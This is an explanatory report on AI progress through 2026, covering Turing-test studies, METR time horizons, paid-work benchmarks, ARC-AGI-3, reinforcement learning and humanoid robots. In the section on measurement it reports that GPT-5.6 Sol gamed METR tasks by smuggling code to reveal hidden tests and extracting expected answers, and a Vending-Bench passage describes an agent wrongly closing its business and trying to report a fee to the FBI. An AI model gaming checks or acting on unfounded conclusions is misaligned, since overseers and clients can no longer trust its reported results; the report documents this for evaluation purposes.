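Many critics think the test was too easy. Marcus objects that fooling untrained people for a few minutes does not mean a machine could fool a trained judge for hours. Rahimov and colleagues add that participants alternated between judging and being judged and earned no bonus for a correct answer.

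The researchers also ran their own test, using a model with a persona prompt. Judges identified the machine 44% of the time in a two-minute chat with one partner, and 71% of the time in a five-minute game with two partners and a bonus for being right. Because the researchers changed the length, format and payment together, it is unclear which of these changes helped. Their model was also much smaller than LLaMa-3.1-405B, with about one billion adjustable numbers compared with 405 billion.

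Jones and Bergen tested the effect of time more directly by repeating their experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and games that always lasted 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. LLaMa, the only language model in both experiments, had scored 65% with Prolific participants in the five-minute games. The extra time may have helped judges a little, but a drop of that size could easily be chance. Jones and Bergen did not run the 15-minute games with students, who had been harder to fool.

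The Finnish games were longer still, at 30 to 100 minutes, and 17 of the 36 judges finished with the right answer, 16 with the wrong one and three undecided. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because participants were answering someone else's questions while asking their own, and a typical judge asked only about five. The sample was also so small that the results are compatible with judges having a moderate ability to spot the machine. The study included no weak chatbot like ELIZA for comparison, and the researchers had the model match the length of the human's answers, which removed one possible clue.

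In 23 of their assessments, the Finnish judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right only twice. They apparently believed that a language model could write only textbook Finnish. Judges who relied on what they knew about language models did better. In an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen also describe, the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. That weakness is closer to what French had predicted.

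Nobody has yet shown how well expert judges would do against these models in a long game. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who said they knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than others. But self-described knowledge is a poor substitute for training, and a trained judge would presumably use the strange messages and jailbreaks that worked best. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports that participants in group discussions among 17 people and 19 language models still sometimes mistook models for people, a weaker result than passing the Turing test.

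The milestone also applies only to text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues played short recorded conversations to 397 people and asked whether one of the speakers was human. The nine voice systems, all from 2025 or earlier, were judged human in 7% to 31% of cases, while real people were judged human in 70% to 87%. The systems were nearly as good as people at staying coherent and remembering what had been said. Listeners noticed regular rhythm, weak emotion and missing "ums" and breaths, so the systems fell short mostly in their speech and persona.

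### When humanlike conversation arrived

March 2025 is the best single date for the arrival of humanlike conversation, if that means passing as human to ordinary judges in five-minute text chats. That month, Jones and Bergen first reported that a machine had passed a three-party Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. A control showed that their judges could recognise a weak machine. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, a review of research on intelligence, also treats the result as a pass of the test as Turing first conceived it.

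The ability predates the March 2025 demonstration. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, later passed both the five-minute and the 15-minute versions of the test. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, may also have been able to pass. It convinced 77% of judges in a two-party game when given a persona, but it played in the three-party experiments only without one. A reasonable range is therefore mid-2024, when models that could pass existed, to March 2025, when researchers showed that they could.

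An earlier date would mean accepting an easier test. GPT-4 was tested in 2023 and early 2024 without a human alongside for comparison, and real people still scored higher. Some writers also treat Turing's 70% forecast as a pass mark, which is an even easier standard. Anyone who requires hours of questioning by determined judges, as Kurzweil and Kapor's bet does, would need a later date, because no machine had passed that kind of test by December 2026.

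## Autonomous work on long tasks, 2023 to 2026

When GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in March 2025, the best agents could finish only about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 50 minutes. Later that year, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) noted how little daily life had changed after machines could pass the popular version of the Turing test. One likely reason is that people could not yet leave these machines to work unsupervised.

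### The first agents

Within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, programmers were writing software that prompted it repeatedly so that it could work on long tasks autonomously. The best known of these programs, Auto-GPT, took a goal such as researching a market, had GPT-4 split it into smaller tasks, and let it work through them using web searches and files. Auto-GPT quickly became popular, but it seldom finished anything long. It might repeat a search or keep revising its plan while the user's bill went up. The standard version of GPT-4 could take in only about 6,000 words at once, so it lost early findings unless the program had saved them.

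METR later estimated GPT-4's time horizon at roughly five minutes, meaning it could do only a few minutes' work alone. Yet the same model came close to passing for human in Jones and Bergen's two-party test.

### Compounding errors and repair

If an agent has the same chance *e* of making a fatal error at every step, its chance of finishing *n* steps is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls quickly as tasks get longer.

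| Steps right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting an agent's error rate per step to a tenth lets it attempt tasks ten times as long with about the same chance of success. For example, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% turns an agent that usually fails a hundred-step task into one that usually completes it.

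Repair changes the sum because only the errors that remain do any damage. If an agent slips on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine slips out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of finishing a hundred steps rises from 37% to 90%. It makes just as many mistakes as before. (The sum ignores the extra steps that repairs take, and the risk that a repair breaks something else.)

An agent can repair only the errors it notices, and some are easier to notice than others. A program with a typing error usually crashes with an error message showing the faulty line, but an agent that picks a bad supplier may see no sign of the mistake for weeks.

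### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by paying people to do the tasks. These are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most task lengths are the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded. An agent then attempts each task six times, an automatic check scores the attempts, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

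P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, P(t) is the agent's chance of success, *h* is its 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, P(t) is one half.

GPT-5's horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which makes *k* about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task and a 27% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Extending the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute. That figure is only an extrapolation, and METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks. But someone who needs near certainty can clearly delegate only tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon.

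The results also show that accumulating errors explain only some of the failures. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon. For GPT-5 it was more than five times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some tasks evidently needed a skill it lacked.

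### Time horizons from 2019 to 2026

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months on average, with growth speeding up towards the end. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

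In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet look less impressive, and the rise to five hours by the end of 2025 look more impressive.

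The human timings are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. The trend might still be biased if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

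By 2026, evaluators were running out of tasks hard enough to test the best agents. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated how long people would take on the rest. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating made measurement harder still. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests it would face, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Cheating like this takes resourcefulness, but a client would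 still need the work redone.

In November METR updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The week-long tasks that Faisal reported date from the same month.

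Agents did worse on the new tasks that required judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

### Paid projects and a simulated business

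METR's standard tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, unlike most paid work. The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work because freelancers had already been paid to do its projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports 240 projects in 23 fields, which together were worth more than $140,000 and took professionals over 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours each. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

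When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The 15.8% score was still the highest on 7 September 2026, according to Yanakiev (2026). The top score had risen about sixfold in less than a year, but the best agent still failed about five out of six projects.

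One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator and a crude 3D model that did not match it. An evaluator could discover the mismatch only by opening the 3D file. The researchers also built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators, but it put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, almost three times the true figure. They suspect that the judge, like the agents, struggled with professional software.

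An agent that can't recognize bad work has no reason to fix it. In the study, agents were too optimistic about their own output, so a second agent was added to act as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the money ran out. This improved the results, so some of the newer models' gains may come from the better setup.

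On the index, the agents did about as well on long projects as on short ones, or slightly better. This seems to contradict the calculation about compounding errors, but the hours a person would need are a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes. An agent can make a piece of digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music because it cannot do that kind of work at all. A time horizon is therefore a useful measure for programming but a poor one for remote work in general.

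Running a business tests whether an agent can keep working sensibly over a long period when no single step is hard. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine, and left them to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for one human player. But every model failed in some runs. In one, Claude misread the status of a delivery, decided to close the business, and then tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These models are old now, but the runs show how an agent can make an early mistake, never correct it, and keep acting on it.

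Even an agent that passed all such tests might not replace an employee. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects in the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody has already worked out what the client wants, which can be a large part of the job.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI published the best figures on work that people actually delegate to agents. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. Staff had changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from better choices of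 task.

Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

These figures also allow a rough comparison with METR's horizons. A curve of METR's kind, drawn through the two success rates for October, reaches 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. Naam's calculation implies a similar 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. He extrapolates from benchmark scores to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's real figure. He takes the gap as proof that the famous charts are wrong.

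That goes too far, because the two numbers measure different things. METR's tasks all have a solution that a checker can recognise, while some of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate may be impossible or badly explained. Naam also used an extrapolation in a range where METR considers its measurements unreliable. But he is right that an employer should not assume an agent with a 27-hour benchmark horizon can be left alone for 27 hours. OpenAI's own figures also show rapid progress. The same rough curve for March reaches 50% at about 50 minutes, so the horizon in daily use more than doubled in seven months.

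OpenAI's researchers delegated a lot of work to agents despite the failures. By October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. Running time measures only activity, and researchers still complained of poor research judgment and "AI slop".

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents in situations they have not seen before. It places them in small game-like environments without instructions, and they have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, but the leading models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

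By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

The gap between Astra's two scores shows how much a model's score depends on the program around it. OpenAI had already raised GPT-5.6's score by changing two settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning from turn to turn, and the other shortened the record of past events when it grew too long for the model's input. Auto-GPT had gone in circles because it forgot what it had already tried, and both changes address that weakness.

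These environments are small and people solve them without special knowledge, so a high score does not show that an agent would be a good employee. But by November 2026, critics of language models could no longer say, as they could in March, that agents were nearly helpless without familiar examples to follow.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Most of the gains in programming came from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Next-word training teaches a model a great deal about code, but most published code is the finished version, without the failed attempts that came before it. A model trained only on such text gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

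In reinforcement learning, the model practises as an agent. It might attempt to fix the same faulty program eight times, and an automatic test then gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the program works and 0 if it does not. In one common method, the training program compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = reward − average reward

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. The successful attempts get an advantage of 0.75 and the failures −0.25. The training program then adjusts the network to make the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. An attempt still gets the full reward if the model makes a mistake but corrects it after a test fails, so over many thousands of tasks this training favours checking and repair.

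The method needs a quick and reliable way to check results, so it suits programming and mathematics. Epoch AI examined several measures of AI ability and found that progress had sped up mainly in those two fields. Progress did not speed up on a programming test that gave models no outside tools, perhaps because recent training had focused on models that use tools. Training a model to choose a research direction this way is much harder, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

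Easy checking is only part of the explanation, though. Engineers can automatically test much of the code that serves models, yet OpenAI's agents still failed at 75% of tasks involving such code. Training agents to pass tests also risks encouraging them to cheat, because it rewards a pass even when it is dishonest.

More reinforcement learning also did not bring a sudden jump. Greenblatt had thought a large increase might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than two hours. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January update, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer increase it so quickly. METR's November results showed no clear slowdown.

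### What agents could do by December 2026

Agents were most dependable on well-specified software tasks that an automatic test could check. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, felt that coding agents crossed a threshold in November 2025 and could suddenly solve many harder problems. A year later agents could also monitor a training run, but they got a fifth of cases wrong, and a person had to be ready to handle those. Their longest successes were much more impressive than their average ones. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results by an internal model, including proofs that a computer had checked. The next day it withdrew three other manuscripts because of a sign error.

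AI systems could not reliably finish a freelance project to a client's standard, decide which research was worth doing, or judge their own work when no test existed.

How far autonomy lagged behind conversation therefore depends on the work. Agents took about eleven months from March 2025 to reach a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person a working day, and about twenty months to finish some that take a week. Both lags are eight months longer if humanlike conversation is dated from LLaMa-3.1-405B's release in July 2024. For remote work in general, the lag had already reached a year and nine months, and agents had not yet caught up.

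## Robots and physical skill, 2015 to 2026

In June 2015, twenty-three teams brought robots to a fairground in Pomona, California, for the final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge. DARPA, the American military's research agency, had set up the contest after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. Each robot had an hour for eight tasks that might come up in a damaged plant, such as driving a small vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Human operators guided the robots over a deliberately poor radio link. Three robots completed all eight tasks. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took about 44 minutes, partly because it could kneel and roll on wheels instead of walking. Many of the other robots fell over, some while trying to open the door.

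The contest tested driving, walking and the use of hands together. Since then the three have improved at very different speeds.

### Running and jumping

A walking robot's controller is the program that tells each motor what to do. In 2015 engineers mostly derived it from equations for balance. The robot planned where to put its feet and moved slowly, and an unexpected bump could topple it. Researchers now often use a neural network that has practised in a simulator. The method is reinforcement learning, as with agents that write code, but the reward depends on how well the robot moves:

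1. Engineers build a simulated copy of the robot, with the right weights, joints and motor strengths.
2. Many times a second, the network receives the joint angles, the tilt of the body and the requested speed, and returns a target position for each joint.
3. The simulator calculates what happens next and gives a reward for keeping to the requested speed, minus penalties for wasted energy, jerky movement and falls.
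4. The training program adjusts the network to make well-rewarded movements more likely, using thousands of simulated robots at once.
5. Each simulated robot is slightly different. One has a slippery floor, another a heavy arm or a weak motor, and some get random shoves.
6. Engineers copy the finished network onto the real robot.

The variations make up for the simulator's errors. A network that works with thousands of slightly different simulated bodies and floors can usually work with the real ones too. For acrobatics, engineers can add a reward for matching a recording of a person doing a flip or a kick. Practice is also fast, since a simulated fall breaks nothing. In 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes on a single graphics chip.

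Beijing's humanoid half-marathons show how much robots' running had improved by 2026. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026), only 6 of 21 robots finished the first race, in 2025. A year later Lightning, a robot from the smartphone maker Honor, won in a time well under the human record. *Autonomous athletes* (相, 2026) reports the other results below, which come from the World Humanoid Robot Games.

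| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26 |
| High jump | 0.95 m (standing) | 3.4 m (standing) | 2.45 m (with a run-up) |
| Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 57:20 |

The robots did not race under human rules. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* notes that the games had their own categories and conditions, and the sprint winner, Tiangong Ultra, was built specially for track events. Part of the improvement also came from hardware. Tiangong Ultra's developers gave it new joints and a lighter frame, and Lightning has a liquid-cooling system and legs about 95 cm long. The roboticist Alan Fern told the New York Times that the half-marathon reflected the state of Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any significant scientific advance.

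Remote control mattered little for running. The Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that about 40% of the robots found their own way, while people steered the rest. A steered Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48:19. But according to CGTN (2026), the organisers multiplied the times of steered robots by 1.2, which raised its time to about 58 minutes and gave the title to Lightning. Lightning had fallen after hitting a barricade near the end, and people had to help it up.

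### Driving

Driverless taxis became an everyday service much earlier. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened one to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT. By April 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles on public roads with human driving in the same places and estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury.

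Waymo's cars keep to areas the company has mapped in detail, and remote staff can give a car guidance when its software can't resolve a situation. Robotaxi companies can also lose trust quickly. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the next year.

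Driverless taxis are still the clearest exception to the pattern of AI reaching humanlike conversation before physical skill. They have to perceive busy streets and react to them, and they were carrying the public years before GPT-4.5 passed for human. Humanlike conversation therefore came after driving in a few well-mapped cities, but before skilled use of hands and running at a human champion's pace.

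Driving is easier than handling objects in one important way, because a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, and avoid hitting anything. A robot hand has many joints to control, and it has to touch objects, which then move, bend or slip.

### From camera images to motor commands

The main recent advance in manipulation is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces motor commands. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one from the American start-up Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion adjustable numbers. About 4 billion of them started out as Gemma 3, a Google language model that also accepts images, and 860 million make up an "action expert", a smaller network that produces the movements. If someone asks the robot to clean the kitchen, the system works roughly like this:

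1. A planning model looks at the instruction and the camera images and chooses the next small step, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image-making model draws what the cameras should show once the robot has done that step. The words do not specify how to grip the handle, but a picture can.
3. The main model receives the step, the picture, recent images from several cameras and the robot's current joint positions.
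4. The action expert starts with random numbers and adjusts them until they form commands for a short stretch of movement.
5. The robot carries out some or all of these commands, takes new images and repeats the process.

The random start in the fourth step avoids the problem of averaging different demonstrations. Suppose a mug stands behind a vase, and half the people who demonstrated the task reached round the left of the vase and half round the right. A network that had to give a single best answer might average the two routes and hit the vase. The action expert can produce either route, depending on the random numbers it starts with.

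Training resembles next-word prediction, with movements in place of words. The training program adjusts the network to raise

log π(a | o, c)

averaged over all the recordings. Here *o* is what the cameras and joints registered, *c* is the instruction and any other prompt, *a* is the movement that came next, and π is the probability the network gave to that movement. (The method for the action expert only approximates this.)

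Many of the recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer saves the images and commands. Physical Intelligence also uses first-person videos of people doing chores, pictures and text from the internet, and recordings of robots working by themselves, including failed attempts.

Training on failures would normally teach a model to fail. The developers avoid this by labelling each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so the model learns what good and bad attempts look like. When the robot is working, the model's prompt specifies a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes.

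Other developers rely more on simulation. But a simulator needs to be much more accurate for a shirt sliding between two fingers than for a stiff leg on a hard floor, so practice in simulation has helped hands less than legs.

### Laundry, kitchens and factories

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model consistently folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although none of its training recordings showed those arms folding laundry. It succeeded as often as people doing the same task who had an average of 375 hours' practice at steering robots but had never folded laundry with these arms. This is an impressive transfer of skill from one robot to another, but the people were also struggling with clumsy arms, so the result does not show that the robot folds as well as a person using their hands.

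The same model had more trouble with an air fryer. When the researchers asked it to load a sweet potato, it made a few false starts and did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, and after further training on those spoken instructions it could work through the task without help. The researchers searched the training data for similar examples and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from a public collection. The model had evidently combined these with other training, but it still needed a person's instruction to do a chore that most adults could work out alone.

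These were the developer's own tests. Memo, the company Sunday's robot, offers better evidence about ordinary homes because it worked in 20 homes it had never seen. 周 adds that Sunday picked the households from a waiting list and gave the robot no extra training for each home, and that the robot had no hardware failures in several weeks. When people took over by remote control, they did so for less than three minutes on average.

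Memo's 99.8% is a share of working time, not a success rate. If the 121 jobs lasted an hour each, the other 0.2% would be about 15 minutes, enough for at least five rescues, which would still be very few. But the headline figures cover only folding, and none of them measures how fast or how neatly Memo folds.

Other laundry robots get remote help too. Physical Intelligence quotes a partner company that folds laundry for customers and counts how often its "remote specialists" have to step in to get a presentable result. Neatly folded laundry therefore doesn't prove that a robot worked without human help.

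Staged demonstrations provide even weaker evidence. People's Daily Online's *Future home helpers* (2026) shows humanoids folding clothes and clearing desks at a Beijing trade fair, where exhibitors can choose the clothes, the table and the lighting. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) repeats a company's statement that its robot can load washers, chop vegetables and stock shelves. Frandino's *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (2026) reports that in October a San Francisco company was offering home cleaning by humanoid robot. Paying customers are harder to satisfy than trade fair visitors, but a sale does not show how often the robot succeeds or whether a person is controlling it.

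Factories are easier for robots than homes because engineers can put every part in the same place each time. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, over about 1,250 hours. Gobano's towel-folding robot also did real work with a similar advantage, and neither company's robots had to deal with an unfamiliar kitchen.

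### The laundry, LEGO and running milestones

In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines could feasibly reach three physical milestones. The exact wording of the milestones matters for deciding whether machines had reached them by December 2026.

| Milestone | Key wording | Forecast | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 2022 | No |
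| LEGO | "any LEGO set", with "non-specialized" hardware | 2024 | Almost certainly not |
| Running | Beat "the fastest human runners" over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 2028 | Yes, in April 2026 |

Speed is the main obstacle to the laundry milestone. Gobano's robot is slower than a human worker even with towels, which are easier to fold than the shirts, trousers and dresses in a clothing shop. Memo handled a wider range of clothes, but Sunday has not shown that it keeps up with a shop employee. Physical Intelligence compared its model's speed with that of its own earlier models. Robots may well be close to matching the employee's folding quality, which would have satisfied a version of the milestone without the speed requirement.

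The LEGO milestone is hard because the robot must be able to build any set, including large ones with thousands of pieces, some smaller than a fingernail. It must find each piece in a pile, turn it the right way and press it into place without breaking what it has already built. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have built small brick models with robot arms, but they used a gripping tool made for bricks, which the milestone does not allow. No developer is known to have shown a general-purpose robot that can build any set it is given.

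Nobody has held the exact race that the third milestone describes, but Lightning's half-marathon shows that a robot could win it. Lightning averaged 11 minutes 57 seconds per 5 km over more than four times that distance. Berihu Aregawi of Ethiopia took 12:49 when he set a 5 km road record in 2021. The next two self-navigating robots also beat Aregawi's pace, finishing the half-marathon in about 51 and 53 minutes. The slower time works out to about 12:34 per 5 km.

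The robots had a lane to themselves, and their teams had rehearsed on the route. Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026) describes a full overnight trial a week before, with more than 70 teams. A strict judge could object to both conditions, but the survey's wording does not require the robot to weave through a crowd, and human runners also study their courses. Lightning fell near the end of the half-marathon, long after a 5 km race would have ended.

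The race had the latest forecast date of the three, but it is the only one that robots have clearly achieved.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks, the roboticist who had wanted to build bodies first in the 1980s, admits in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that the success of language models without any experience of the world astonished him. But he does not expect the same approach to work for robot hands, because developers are training robots mainly on what people's movements look like and, he thinks, leaving out touch.

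In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles, drops a match, fails to pick it up from the table, and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. No robot hand has anything comparable. People also sense the forces in their muscles, and they use their elbows, legs and feet when handling things.

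Brooks expects that more data will not fix this. He thinks machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record them and put them in a useful form. Speech programs, for example, first divide sound into bands of frequencies, a technique telephone engineers developed to keep what a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, send it and play it back. He also suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas developers usually train a robot to go straight from what it senses to its next movement.

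Developers reply with an analogy to language. Physical Intelligence points out that general language models overtook programs built for a single language task, because broad training helped with each one. The company expects robots to follow the same path, and π0.7 offers some support. It matched or beat the company's specialist models at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was more confident still. Scientific American quotes him in March 2025 calling general-purpose humanoids a "few-years-away problem". (Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to robot developers, while Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has to explain to investors why they lack legs.)

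The strongest evidence against Brooks is that π0.7 peels vegetables and operates an espresso machine using only camera images and joint positions. Camera images evidently contain some information about force, perhaps because a soft object visibly deforms when a gripper squeezes it. The match experiment is also weak evidence against him, since the woman did light the match. But she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice with working fingertips.

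The laundry results are less of a problem for his argument. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who explains that folding towels and T-shirts needs only a simple pinch, a view of the cloth and an accuracy of one to three centimetres. A robot can therefore get very good at folding without getting much closer to lighting a match. More recordings will not help if they all leave out the information a task depends on.

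Brooks also predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. It is too early to judge that prediction. Two Chinese companies, AGIBOT and Unitree, each shipped more than 5,000 general-purpose robots in 2025, according to figures cited by the Associated Press, but shipments do not show that the robots do skilled manual work or earn back their cost.

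Better tests of dexterity exist. At the Beijing games, 相 reports, robot hands weighed powder, opened caps and picked up beans with tweezers, although teams could practise for a fixed list of eight tasks. Holson has proposed fifteen tasks that an eight-year-old could do. In one, a humanoid must hang up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out, and fasten at least one button. In another, it must clean peanut butter off its own hand.

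## Explanations of why conversation came first

There are five common explanations for why chatbots came before household robots: evolution, data, feedback, tolerance of error, and money. People who offer them usually have only those two cases in mind, and almost any explanation can be made to fit both. A harder test is whether each explanation also fits other abilities that AI gained early or late.

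Six cases make a reasonable test of these explanations. Image recognition improved abruptly around 2012. Machines passed for human in dialogue by March 2025. A robot beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates AI's ability to solve some of the hardest open problems in mathematics to about mid-May 2026. By November 2026, agents could finish some software tasks that take a person a week. Robots still handle objects badly except in a few chores.

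### Evolution and the size of the genome

Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, developed a careful version of the evolutionary explanation in December 2024. He thought Moravec's version was incomplete because a skill's age alone is a poor guide to how hard it is for computers. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

Erdil argues that the human genome is too small to specify most of what a brain stores. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing their strengths at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. He puts the genome at about 400 megabytes, or 1/250,000 of that. (Two bits for each of its 3 billion letters would give 750 megabytes, but the conclusion is the same.) Genes can therefore specify the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some instincts, but a child has to learn nearly everything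 else. On this view, evolution improved the way children learn to catch a ball, rather than supplying the finished skill.

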